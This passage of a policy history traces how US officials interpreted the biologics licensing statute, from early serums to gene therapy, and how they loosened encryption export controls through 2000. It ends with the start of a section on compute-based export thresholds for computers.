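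Safety scares sometimes pushed officials the other way. Companies began selling rattlesnake venom for epilepsy after a report that a patient's fits had stopped following a snakebite. In 1912 officials ruled that venom needed no licence. They then bought samples and found bacteria in 39 percent of the solutions and in all the tablets sold for injection, and they learned of several deaths. They refused one company a licence in 1913 and ruled the next year that venom was a "toxin" under the Act because animals injected with it produce an antitoxin.

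That ruling had an unplanned effect on hay fever treatment. In April 1914 officials had told a manufacturer that pollen injections fell outside the Act. But some scientists thought that pollen also produced antitoxins, and excluding pollen would have weakened the case for regulating venom. Officials reversed their position within a year, probably to keep the two decisions consistent. Congress later added allergy products to the statute.

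The boldest reading extended the Act to arsphenamine, an arsenic compound that was far better against syphilis than earlier remedies. Chemists synthesised it, so it was not a biologic in any ordinary sense. The Public Health Service had supervised its manufacture during the First World War under a wartime law. When import controls were about to end in 1919, officials obtained a legal opinion that arsphenamine was an "analogous product", mainly because doctors injected it and only animal tests could show whether a batch was too toxic. This treated a synthetic compound as analogous to a serum, even though the Act did not cover a real serum that patients drank.

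### Powers that were not in the Act

Officials were less cautious about how to regulate the products they did license, and took several steps the Act did not expressly authorise. In 1905, at the request of manufacturers and pharmacists, they issued a standard for measuring the strength of diphtheria antitoxin. In 1909 they adopted general rules on manufacturing methods. They also asked companies to recall weak or contaminated products, and in 1919 they wrote recalls into the regulations.

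Their most powerful tool was lot release, under which a manufacturer tests each batch, sends the results and samples to the government, and cannot sell the batch until officials clear it. The idea grew out of a fear in 1917 that German agents might contaminate medicines. The laboratory's director thought ordinary checks were enough for most products, but he wanted to test three serums that companies made less well than the research institute that had developed them. Officials doubted they could legally require the tests, so they asked the manufacturers to cooperate, and the manufacturers did. A 1919 regulation made the tests compulsory where officials wanted them, and by 1932 they applied to every licensed product.

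The Public Health Service's lawyers concluded in 1945 that lot release was unlawful, and the next set of regulations left it out. The Service continued the practice anyway. In 1960 the top lawyer of its parent department overruled the Service's lawyers, and the requirement returned to the regulations.

Officials had asked Congress for clearer powers in 1914. The industry opposed the bill at first. The House did not pass it until December 1916, and the Senate never took it up. The Service's informal methods protected patients, but they depended on manufacturers' consent. Congress had never approved them, and no court seems to have tested them while the 1902 Act was in force.

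### Seventy years without a firm test of effectiveness

The Public Health Service gradually began to refuse useless products as well. In 1919 the Surgeon General announced that new biologics needed satisfactory evidence that they worked, where such evidence could be obtained. A 1934 regulation made the evidence compulsory for new products, though older ones could stay on the market without it.

In 1944 Congress replaced the 1902 Act with section 351 of the Public Health Service Act, which is still the legal basis for licensing biologics. The new section kept the old list and added arsphenamine. The House version would have let officials set standards for safety, purity, potency and "efficaciousness". After talks with the industry, the government asked the Senate to delete the last of these standards, and it did. The Public Health Service's lawyers took this to mean that Congress had not required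 biologics to work, and officials dropped the 1934 rule.

In 1962 Congress required manufacturers to prove that new chemical drugs were effective, but left biologics out. The gap became a scandal in 1971, when an employee of the National Institutes of Health unit that regulated biologics accused the unit of knowingly allowing weak flu vaccine onto the market. Congress's auditors found that experts did not generally recognise 28 percent of licensed biologics as effective. In 1972 the government moved regulation of biologics to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which already regulated chemical drugs.

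The FDA soon required proof of effectiveness for both old and new biologics. Its authority to do so was doubtful because it relied partly on the drug statute, but the manufacturers' association accepted the change. The agency now bases the requirement on the word "potency" in section 351, although government lawyers had held for decades that "potency" did not cover effectiveness.

### Recombinant DNA and the Coordinated Framework

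In the 1970s scientists learned to move a gene from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. A bacterium given the human gene for a protein will make that protein, and a factory can grow the bacteria in large tanks. This undermined the assumption that human proteins had to come from human or animal tissue.

Some scientists feared that altered bacteria would escape and cause disease. After a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975, NIH issued guidelines that sorted experiments by risk and banned some of them. Researchers then carried out hundreds of thousands of experiments without the feared accidents. According to the National Academies chapter *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*, NIH lifted the ban in 1978, and nearly 90 percent of recombinant experiments were exempt by about 1985.

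The guidelines were easy to revise, but they covered only one technique, recombinant DNA, and omitted other ways of altering genes, such as fusing cells. They bound only institutions with federal funding, although many companies followed them voluntarily. As products came closer to sale, several members of Congress asked whether biotechnology needed its own law.

The White House answered in June 1986 with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the new products among existing agencies under existing laws. The FDA would handle medicines and food, the Department of Agriculture plants and animals, and the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides and many microbes. The reasoning was that risk depends on what a product is and how people use it. The same technique can make a harmless protein or a dangerous one, so the technique is a poor guide to how strictly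 to regulate. Industry leaders had also warned that heavy regulation would let Japan and Europe take the business.

The FDA still treated every recombinant medicine as new, even if it matched one already on sale, so each had to go through full review. Reviewers worried about bacterial toxins in the product and about cells whose added genes might change over time. Under the Framework, the recombinant technique would not decide which law applied, but it could affect what evidence a company had to provide.

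The same approach worked less well in agriculture. The Department of Agriculture relied on an old statute that gave it powers over plant pests. Its 1987 rules mostly covered plants engineered with genetic material from a pest, so the statute applied to the new products only because most engineers then used such material. Later methods did not need it, and in 2016 the department told a Pennsylvania researcher that it would not review a mushroom he had edited with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

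### Changing the evidence one product at a time

A licence puts the burden of proof on the company, because the product stays off the market until the FDA is satisfied. Before human trials, the company gives the agency the product's composition, manufacturing method, animal test results and trial design. Trials can begin unless the agency objects. The company then submits the trial results, and for a biologic the agency also inspects the factory.

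This gives reviewers many chances to ask for something new. If a new method could leave bacterial toxins in a medicine, reviewers can require a test for them without a change to the statute. Harry Meyer, who headed the FDA's drugs and biologics centre in the mid-1980s, told the symposium that case-by-case review would find such problems. For common types of product, the agency published "points to consider", non-binding documents that described the evidence reviewers expected. It issued them for interferons (proteins that cells release against viruses) and monoclonal antibodies (identical antibodies made by a single line of cells).

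The FDA could also drop requirements it no longer needed. As tests improved, it could describe some recombinant proteins and antibodies in enough detail that checking every batch added little. In 1995 it ended batch-by-batch release for these products, and the next year it stopped requiring a separate licence for the factories that made them. In 1997 Congress replaced the separate product and factory licences with a single licence for all biologics.

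Case-by-case review is slow, and a company cannot be sure at the start what reviewers will want. The National Academies put the typical time for approving a new drug in the mid-1980s at six to eight years, and the cost at tens of millions of dollars. A large company can bear that delay and expense more easily than a small one.

### Why insulin was a drug

Insulin's legal classification was an accident that lasted a long time. Researchers at the University of Toronto isolated insulin from animal pancreases in 1922. It came from a gland, so the Public Health Service treated it like other gland extracts and told manufacturers that it needed no licence. The university held the patent and tested every batch itself.

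The insulin patent was due to expire on 23 December 1941, and someone had to take over the testing. There was a strong case for classing insulin as a biologic, since it came from animals, doctors injected it and only animal tests could establish its strength. But the Service's leaders preferred research to regulation. They told their superiors that the 1902 Act did not appear to authorise batch testing, although the Service had been testing batches of other products for years. The day before the patent expired, Congress assigned insulin testing to the FDA under the drug statute.

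Eli Lilly's recombinant human insulin reached the market as a drug in 1982, four years after bacteria first produced it. Other recombinant proteins took different regulatory routes.

| Recombinant protein | First American use | Year | Approved as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | Diabetes | 1982 | Drug |
| Growth hormone | Children who make too little of it | 1985 | Drug |
| Interferon alfa | A rare leukaemia | 1986 | Biologic |
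| Tissue plasminogen activator | Dissolving clots after heart attacks | 1987 | Biologic |
| Erythropoietin | Anaemia from kidney disease | 1989 | Biologic |

It is hard to find a scientific principle in this. Erythropoietin is a hormone, like insulin, and Korwek found no clear reason for treating it as a biologic. Urokinase, another protein that dissolves clots, was a drug. The FDA's two medicine centres divided the products between them in a 1991 agreement, often without giving legal reasons. The agency seems mostly to have left each type of product with the centre that already regulated it, even after manufacturers changed how they made it. This was predictable for companies and did little harm while both routes required similar evidence.

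### The missing route for copies

The difference raised costs once patents began to expire. In 1984 Congress created a short approval route for generic drugs. A generic manufacturer has to show that its product contains the same active ingredient and delivers it to the body in the same way. It can then rely on the original company's trials, which saves most of the cost. The route covered only products approved under the drug statute. Section 351 had no equivalent, so a company that wanted to copy a licensed biologic had to run its own full trials.

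There was a scientific reason for caution, since a second manufacturer with different cells could not make an exact copy of a complex protein. But the European Union accepted products that were similar enough, and approved its first "biosimilar" in 2006. The FDA could not do the same, however flexible its reviewers were, because the statute did not let one company rely on another's trials.

Congress created an American approval route for biosimilars in 2010, as part of the Affordable Care Act. A biosimilar must be "highly similar" to the original, with no clinically meaningful differences in safety, purity or potency. The original is protected from such copies for twelve years, compared with five for a new chemical drug. The FDA licensed the first American biosimilar in 2015, 31 years after the generic drug law. The delay raised costs for patients and insurers. According to the FDA, biologics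 accounted for about 5 percent of American prescriptions in 2024 but about half of spending on medicines.

The 2010 law let the FDA largely decide how much evidence to require and waive studies it thought unnecessary. In October 2025 the agency proposed to stop asking many biosimilar developers for large trials comparing patients' results, saying that laboratory tests had become better at detecting differences from the original drug. Because Congress had already created the approval route, the agency could adjust it without another statute.

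The same law ended insulin's odd position by adding "protein" to the list in section 351 and providing that old drug approvals for such products would become biologic licences on 23 March 2020. The FDA had to decide how long a chain of amino acids must be to count as a protein, and drew the line at more than 40. Insulin has 51, so it became a biologic. Glucagon, which raises blood sugar, has 29 and stayed a drug. Congress had also excluded chemically synthesised proteins, but it removed that exception in December 2019.

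While insulin was regulated as a drug, no company won approval for a true generic version, because it is harder to prove that two proteins are the same than that two small molecules are. After insulin was reclassified as a biologic, manufacturers could seek a licence for an "interchangeable" version, which pharmacists may substitute for the original without a new prescription, subject to state law. The FDA approved the first interchangeable insulin in July 2021.

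### Gene and cell therapy

In 1993 the FDA announced that section 351 already covered cell therapy and gene therapy. Cell therapy gives patients living cells that have been altered or grown outside the body. Gene therapy changes how a patient's genes work, often by using a modified virus to carry a gene into cells. The agency regulated virus-based gene therapies as biologics and chemically synthesised ones as drugs.

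The first group fits the old list fairly well, since in Korwek's view a modified virus can easily count as analogous to a virus. Cells are harder to fit. They might be analogous to blood, which Congress added in 1970, but liver or nerve cells have little in common with it. In 1997 a federal court had to decide whether rabbit and human fetal cells for treating diabetes were biologics. The regulations covered products that worked through a "specific immune process", and the court found that the cells qualified because the treatment avoided an immune response. Korwek reasonably objects that avoiding an immune response does not fit that definition.

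The awkward definitions did not stop the FDA from judging the products. In December 2023 it licensed the first CRISPR treatment, which edits the blood-forming cells of people with sickle cell disease. The evidence came from a small trial without a comparison group, in which 29 of the 31 patients with enough follow-up went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. The trial could be convincing despite its size because patients had suffered such crises repeatedly before treatment. The FDA also expects gene therapy developers to follow patients for up to 15 years, since an edit in the wrong place might cause cancer long afterwards.

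Individualised gene editing is a bigger challenge because licensing assumes one product treats many people, so a company can test it on some of them before selling it to others. But families with the same rare disease may have different mutations, each needing its own version of the treatment. In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, whose body could not properly clear ammonia from his blood. A team had designed the treatment for his mutation in about six months. The FDA allowed it as an experiment for one patient. KJ could later eat more protein and needed less medicine, though his doctors did not call him cured.

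In November 2025 the FDA's commissioner and the head of its biologics centre proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway to market for such treatments. A developer would need to identify the specific fault that causes the disease, show that the treatment had corrected it, and show that patients did better than people with the disease usually do. After several consecutive patients had benefited from versions made for them, the agency would move towards approval, and the developer would keep collecting evidence. The agency published draft guidance on the pathway in 2026.

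This would be a large change in what counts as enough evidence, without a new definition of "biologic". Families with a disease too rare for a trial may otherwise have no treatment. But a few successes cannot reveal uncommon harms, and developers may be tempted to count only the patients who did well. Guidance is also easy to withdraw, so a company that invests under one set of officials may face different demands from the next.

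### Wording, expertise and the power to license

One explanation for this regime's long life is that expert staff with licensing power mattered more than the statute's wording. Veterinary medicine supports this view. In 1913 Congress passed a law on animal biologics with almost the same list, and put the Department of Agriculture in charge of it. The two agencies then reached different results from similar words. In the 1980s the FDA licensed human interferon as a biologic, while interferon for cattle was treated as a drug because it did not work through a specific immune process. Korwek points out that neither the veterinary statute nor the department's regulations contained that requirement at the time.

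Classification errors also became less serious after 1938, when Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. That statute defined "drug" so broadly that a medicine that was not a biologic usually still needed the FDA's approval, which is partly why the vague wording in section 351 was tolerable. By contrast, a broadband service that falls outside Title II escapes most federal regulation.

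But expertise did not make officials want to use their powers. NIH's scientists knew more about biologics than almost anyone, and its regulatory staff repeatedly suggested licensing hormones, but successive Surgeons General refused. NIH's leaders regarded enforcement as a distraction from research. The FDA saw regulation as its main job, and within months of taking over from NIH it began requiring proof of effectiveness. Expertise also costs money, some of which has come from fees on drug companies since 1992.

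The wording mattered most where officials could not interpret their way around it. Deleting "efficaciousness" in 1944 helped keep doubtful products on sale for nearly three decades. The agency also could not create a route for biosimilars by reinterpreting the law. In 1968 a federal appeals court rejected the government's claim that whole blood was analogous to a therapeutic serum, because doctors use blood to replace what a patient has lost, not to give immunity. Another appeals court had ruled the opposite way on blood plasma. Congress settled the dispute in 1970 by adding blood to the statutory list.

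On balance, the licensing power let the regime keep adjusting its demands for evidence, while the statute's wording explains several of its worst delays. The phrase "analogous product" gave officials room to cover new products, but they could have used it to cover insulin in 1923 and did not.

Officials now have less room to interpret these definitions. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA could not choose to regulate a medical device as a drug merely because the product met both definitions. Since 2024, courts have no longer had to defer to agencies' readings of statutes, including the FDA's reading of words such as "protein" and "analogous". They still give weight to an agency's scientific judgments, such as whether a trial is good enough, so the FDA's power to vary the evidence it requires is safer from legal challenge than its power to read the list of biological products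 broadly.

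## Control lists the executive can rewrite: encryption exports

Congress wrote the list of biological products into a statute, so officials could interpret its words broadly but could not add new ones. In export law, Congress authorises control lists, which are official lists of items that need an export licence, and executive departments decide what goes on them. In 1990 the strictest of these lists covered nearly all encryption, the scrambling of data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Congress then debated the subject for years without passing a law, yet by the end of 2000 American companies could sell almost any commercial encryption product to almost any customer abroad.

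### Why encryption was a munition

After the Second World War, governments and their armed forces bought nearly all encryption equipment. The United States put it on the Munitions List, alongside fighter aircraft and artillery. The State Department kept this list, with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Goods with both civilian and military uses went on the Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department ran under a different statute. Exporters faced very different rules under the two lists, according to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study by sixteen experts, done at Congress's request.

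| | Munitions List | Commerce Control List |
|---|---|---|
| Department in charge | State | Commerce |
| Reason for listing an item | "Inherently military in character" | Technical performance |
| Time limit for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Similar products sold by foreign firms | Officials could ignore them | Officials had to consider them |
| Regular review of entries | No | Yes |
| Appeal to a judge | No | Yes |

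An exporter of munitions needed a licence that named the product and the customer. That suited a firm selling cipher machines to an embassy, but a software company that sold through shops and resellers often did not know who its customers were, and approval could take weeks or months. Officials also read the Munitions List broadly and controlled programs that contained no encryption if a customer could plug it in, although the regulations did not mention such programs.

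The government had been more relaxed about exports of aircraft than of encryption. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, point out that it let Boeing sell the 707 airliner abroad even though the air force flew military versions of it. Diffie and Landau both worked for a computer company with foreign customers, so they were not neutral in this dispute, but their history is detailed and mostly matches the official documents.

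### How encryption left the military

Traditional ciphers required the sender and recipient to share a secret key in advance. A government can send a key by courier, but a shop cannot do that for every new customer. In the 1970s university researchers, Diffie among them, solved this problem with public-key cryptography, in which each person publishes one key and keeps a related one secret. Anyone can scramble a message with the published key, but only the holder of the secret key can read it.

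Export law gave the NSA only a little leverage over this research. An NSA employee unofficially warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break the export rules. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway (National Research Council, *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy*, 1996). The agency eventually settled for a voluntary scheme in which cryptographers could show it their papers before publication.

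In 1977 the government published the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for civilian use that IBM had developed with advice from the NSA. Banks adopted it widely. Personal computers later let people run ciphers as ordinary software, and online shopping gave the public a reason to want encryption. These changes undermined the assumption that secrecy was mainly a military need.

American firms also said that foreigners could already buy strong encryption elsewhere. By March 1996 Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. The National Research Council's experts read the foreign brochures and manuals and were less impressed. One British program, for example, accepted keys a single character long. Few foreign firms built encryption into everyday software such as word processors, and more than half of the world's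 information technology sales came from the United States. The experts concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption, though they could not stop major powers from making their own ciphers.

### Why a fixed key length dated so quickly

Officials at first tried to separate civilian from military encryption by strength, usually measured by the length of the key in bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. If the cipher has no other weakness, an attacker has to try them one by one. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) searched for a key this way with a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. Trying every key would have taken 15 days, but the student found the right one in eight.

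Each extra bit doubles the search time, so the same computer would have needed up to a month for a 41-bit key. A 56-bit key, the length that DES uses, has 16 more bits than a 40-bit key, so it would have taken 2^16, or 65,536, times as long, which is about 2,750 years.

But an attacker with money would have used custom chips instead of that computer. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, calculated that a business spending $300,000 on such chips could find a 56-bit key in three hours on average. They assumed that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months. Each doubling cancels out one bit of key length, so in 24 years a 56-bit key would be as weak as a 40-bit key was in 1996. They recommended at least 75 bits for immediate protection and 90 bits for new systems, which might have to protect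 secrets for 20 years.

The protection a 40-bit legal limit allowed businesses therefore halved every 18 months, although no one amended the limit. Longer keys cost almost nothing extra to use, so customers had no reason to accept short ones.

### The 40-bit concession of 1992

Before 1992 the State Department decided case by case whether software that encrypted data could come off the Munitions List. That year the government agreed with the software industry that mass-market programs could move to the Commerce list if they used either of two ciphers from RSA Data Security, with keys of no more than 40 bits. The public keys that protected those keys could be no longer than 512 bits. Public keys have to be much longer than ordinary ones because attackers have shortcuts against them. The State Department published the technical conditions in a newsletter, so it could change them without consulting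 the public.

The National Research Council's experts could find no analysis behind the 40-bit limit on exported encryption keys and thought it was probably a political compromise. In 1992 a personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month. Diffie and Landau doubt that the limit pleased the NSA, because interception equipment has to decide within a fraction of a second whether a message is worth keeping, and it can't do that if a large share of messages are encrypted, even weakly.

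The limit also affected Americans, although no law restricted the encryption they could use at home. Making and supporting two versions of a product was expensive. Netscape offered a weak version of its web browser for download and sold a stronger one in shops, and most Americans used the download because it was more convenient. Microsoft shipped one version of Windows NT worldwide with 40-bit encryption and left customers to replace the encryption.

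### Key recovery and the rule of December 1996

The government preferred to allow strong encryption as long as officials could obtain the keys. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls with an 80-bit cipher while federal agencies kept copies of the keys. Nearly all the written comments opposed the plan, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard in 1994. Hardly anyone outside government bought the chip.

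It then tried to get the same result through export controls. In November 1996 President Clinton ordered the transfer of all commercial encryption to the Commerce list. Until then, exporters had generally needed the State Department's approval for keys longer than 40 bits, and the department granted it mainly to banks and to American companies' foreign branches. Under the new rule, which the Commerce Department published in the Federal Register (1996) on 30 December, companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, which would let officials with legal authority read a user's data without the user's knowledge or cooperation. Each company had to submit a business plan, and the Commerce Department checked every six months that the company was following it. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length.

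The Commerce Department now made the decisions, and other agencies reviewed applications, including the Justice Department for the first time. Staff moved from the State Department to do the work, so exporters had reason to doubt that much would change. The President also exempted encryption from the provisions on foreign availability, one of the Commerce list's main protections, on the grounds that exports could harm national security even if foreign firms sold the same products, and that the relevant facts were secret. The rule took effect the day it was published, and the public could comment only afterwards. The whole Commerce system was running on the President's emergency powers because the Export Administration Act had lapsed in 1994.

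The plan did not last two years. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. In September the administration gave up on requiring key recovery. Under a rule in the Federal Register (1998), companies could export 56-bit products after a single review to all but seven countries (Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria). They could also export products with longer keys to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and to insurers, hospitals and online shops in approved countries. The shops could use these products to take orders and payments, but not to let customers send each other messages.

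### The Wassenaar changes of 1998

Export controls work poorly if other countries sell the same goods, so during the Cold War the United States coordinated its controls with its allies. Afterwards a looser group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, took over, with 33 members that included former enemies. The members agree on a common list, but each government decides how to apply it.

Until December 1998 the common list covered encryption of any key length but exempted mass-market software of any strength. At a meeting in Vienna that month, the members removed controls on all products with keys of up to 56 bits and on mass-market products, now including hardware, with keys of up to 64 bits. Mass-market software with longer keys lost its exemption, which extended controls, at least on paper, to strong products that several countries had never restricted.

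The American and German governments each presented the 1998 Wassenaar agreement as favorable to their own position. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Applauds Agreement on Encryption in International Export Control* (1998) quoted an American envoy who praised the "stronger regulatory framework". *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998) reports the German government's announcement that members had relaxed controls and that there would be no key recovery. In its *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998), the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical standards, deplored the new limits on software.

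American officials hoped that countries without controls would now adopt them. Reports then emerged that an American-led surveillance network called Echelon was intercepting commercial communications in Europe. Diffie and Landau think these reports turned European governments towards strong encryption as a defence against American spying.

### Retail products and published code in 2000

In September 1999 the Clinton administration announced that it would largely stop using key length to decide what companies could export. *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that ran the control list, put this into effect on 14 January 2000. Until then, exporters of products with keys longer than 56 bits had mostly needed either a licence or a customer in a favoured industry. The new rule let them sell products of any key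 length to any private customer outside the seven excluded countries. They had to submit each product for a technical review, but could ship it after 30 days unless the bureau objected.

The rule also created a category of "retail" products, which exporters could sell to foreign governments as well. To decide whether a product was retail, the bureau looked at how many copies the company sold, how it sold them, and how much help or modification customers needed. Large routers and similar network equipment did not qualify, since foreign communications networks are what the NSA most wants to intercept. The new test suited software better than key length had, because it depended on a product's market and did not go out of date as computers became faster.

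The rules were lightest for published source code, the form of a program that people write and read before a computer translates it into object code, which the machine runs. Anyone could now post encryption source code on the internet if users did not have to pay a fee to build commercial products from it. The author only had to email the bureau the web address or a copy.

European Union governments agreed in June 2000 to let encryption move freely among themselves and a few close partners. The Clinton administration announced matching changes within weeks, and the bureau published them in the Federal Register (2000) on 19 October. For 23 countries, the new rule dropped the 30-day wait and the distinction between private and government customers. It also freed object code compiled from free published source code, and exempted from review products that encrypted only short-range wireless signals.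 The last change was necessary because the definition of encryption had begun to cover refrigerators and washing machines.

In December 2000 the Wassenaar members dropped the 64-bit limit on mass-market products that they had adopted two years earlier. The United States followed in June 2002 but kept a 30-day review, according to the Department of Commerce's *2003 Foreign Policy Report* (2003).

### Source code as speech

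Three Americans argued in court that the controls violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The State Department had let one of them, an engineer named Philip Karn, export a book that contained encryption source code but not a disk with the same code on it. A federal judge in Washington rejected his challenge. The judge found that the government was regulating what the disk could do rather than any ideas it expressed, and declined to second-guess the President on foreign policy. The 1996 rule kept the distinction between books and disks, though officials reserved the right to control printed code that a scanner could read.

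Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him he would need licences for the programs but not for a textbook chapter that contained encryption code. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that source code is "inherently functional". In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed the decision, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new regulations.

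Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written a cipher as a graduate student, came closest to overturning the system. On 6 May 1999, in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, two of three judges held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a licence on vague national security grounds, they had no firm deadline for resolving disputes or appeals, and applicants could not go to court. The judges also declined to separate the rules on source code from the other encryption rules, so their decision threatened all of them. The dissenting judge argued that most people use source code to protect their data and very few to express themselves.

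The Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision less than five months later, on 30 September 1999, so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. In January 2000 the court sent the case back to the original judges to consider the new rules, and the Commerce Department told Bernstein the next month that he could post his code, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The Sixth Circuit's view that source code is speech still stands, but no appeals court has made a final ruling on whether the government may require a licence to publish it.

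### What drove the change

The litigation probably explains the special treatment of published source code better than it explains the other changes. The January 2000 rule let authors publish without waiting for permission, which removed the requirement that had troubled the judges in *Bernstein* and gave the government a reason to ask the courts to reconsider. But officials had already relaxed export controls on 56-bit products and for whole industries in 1998, when a trial court in California had ruled for Bernstein but two other trial courts had sided with the government.

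Industry pressure had the most effect once it reached Congress. The SAFE bill, which would have ended most encryption licensing, had 258 co-sponsors in the 435-member House, a majority but fewer than the 290 votes needed to override a veto if everyone voted. Five committees had approved versions of the bill, two of them much stricter than the original, when the administration announced in September 1999 that it would relax the rules itself. Vice President Al Gore was also running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley. Diffie and Landau conclude that the administration gave in on substance to keep control of the list.

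The availability of foreign encryption products mattered less in the mid-1990s than industry claimed, because those products were often poor. It mattered a great deal by 2000, when the administration openly matched the European rules so that American companies would not lose sales. Open-source software, which volunteers in many countries write and share, also weakened the controls. If an American program was exported without encryption, foreign programmers could add it.

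Government agencies also had less reason to resist. The military wanted to buy cheaper commercial software, but companies would not build strong encryption into it while they could not export it. Officials had justified the controls to the public by talking about criminals, which pushed their proposals towards what the police wanted, such as court-ordered access to particular messages. The intelligence agencies wanted to collect large volumes of foreign traffic and lost interest in proposals that did not help them do so.

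Officials could rewrite the control list without a vote, so they could act quickly once they changed their minds, although the list's design does not explain why they did. They rewrote the rules four times between the end of 1996 and October 2000. The same freedom let them resist change for longer than a more constrained agency might have. The National Research Council's experts had recommended in mid-1996 that DES products be easy to export, but the administration spent the next two years on key recovery instead.

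### Export-grade ciphers until 2015

The 1992 limits remained in software long after they were removed from the rules. Web browsers and websites use a standard protocol to set up secure connections. In the 1990s its designers included "export-grade" options, with 40-bit ciphers and 512-bit public keys, so American products could legally communicate with customers abroad. Hardly anyone needed these options after 2000, but programmers left them in so old software would keep working.

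In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack they called FREAK. Someone who controlled part of the network between a browser and a website could alter the browser's opening message so that the website offered an export-grade 512-bit key. A flaw in several popular browsers, including Apple's, made them accept it. By then an attacker could break such a key in about seven hours with around $100 of rented computing power. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website. Two months later another group disclosed a similar attack called Logjam, which initially worked against about 8 percent of the million most popular websites. Browser makers then removed the old options.

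This harm is easy to leave out of an assessment of the controls because it fell on people who had nothing to do with exports, fifteen years after the government changed its policy. It also shows a limit of flexible lists, since officials could remove a number from the rules in a day but could not remove it from software around the world.

### Survival or retreat

Encryption is still on the Commerce list. The controls formally apply to products that use ordinary ciphers with keys longer than 56 bits, as nearly all modern products do, but broad exceptions cover most sales. Officials have kept trimming the paperwork. They expected one revision, published in the Federal Register as *Encryption Simplification* (2008), to save the public about $14,000 a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) let companies classify most products themselves and report once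 a year. Since 2021, most people who publish encryption code have not had to notify anyone. Companies still need licences for embargoed countries and for some sales to foreign governments, such as sales of powerful network equipment or tools for breaking encryption. Encryption designed for military use remains on the Munitions List.

The National Research Council's experts identified two purposes for the regime, and whether it survived depends on which one is used to judge it. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, though senior intelligence officials accepted even then that the delay could not last. Diffie and Landau judge that the policy worked for about forty of its fifty years. Since 2000 it has done little to keep strong encryption from ordinary customers abroad, so the government retreated from this purpose.

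The other purpose, to let the government see and influence what companies were building, lasted longer. In the 2002 fiscal year, companies submitted 915 requests for review, covering 1,538 encryption products, while the Commerce Department rejected only 11 licence applications. The government had given up most of its power to refuse exports but could still inspect many products, at least until companies began to classify their own.

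Overall, the government relaxed its encryption export controls but kept the control list. Relaxing them was sensible because the old limits were weakening security for Americans as well as foreigners. But the process does poorly on accountability, since officials set the limits with little public explanation, and for most of the period exporters could not challenge a refusal in court.

The executive also kept the power to reimpose export controls it had lifted. The SAFE bill would have taken that power from the Commerce Department, but it never became law. After the attacks of September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. The Bush administration could have tightened the export rules without asking Congress, but it showed no interest, and Gregg dropped the idea within weeks.

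## Numerical thresholds: export limits on computing power

The 40-bit limit on encryption keys became outdated as computers got faster. American officials have had similar trouble with limits on computer exports for more than thirty years. They control exports of powerful computers because foreign armed forces can use them to design weapons and simulate nuclear explosions. To decide which computers to control, they have usually used a compute threshold, which is a quantity of computing that triggers legal requirements. Some AI laws now use compute thresholds too.

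Regulators like numerical thresholds because they are easy to check. An exporter can work out a computer's rating from its design, and two firms selling the same machine should get the same rating. Officials can also change a threshold without rewriting the definitions around it.

Numerical limits can fail in three ways, though. Ordinary products can improve until they exceed the limit, which then covers goods nobody meant to control. The measure can stop tracking the risk because engineers find a way to reach dangerous performance that it does not count. And firms can design products that fall just below the limit.

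### The MTOPS limits, 1992 to 2002

The Commerce Department rated computers by "composite theoretical performance", an estimate of how many million operations a machine could do each second if nothing slowed it down (MTOPS). In 1992 the department required an export licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for Congress. It raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994.

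In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Allies such as Japan and the countries of Western Europe needed no licence, while Iran, North Korea and a few others could buy almost nothing. The limits mattered most in the third tier, which had about fifty countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel.

| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in the third tier (MTOPS) |
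|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002, doubling about once a year. Some of the increase came from relaxing controls after the Cold War, but cheap computers were also quickly becoming more powerful. A new desktop computer in 2004 rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence for China under the 1996 limit. Officials therefore based the limits on what the industry was about to sell. In August 2000 they expected computers with eight processors, rated at 26,000 MTOPS, to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000.

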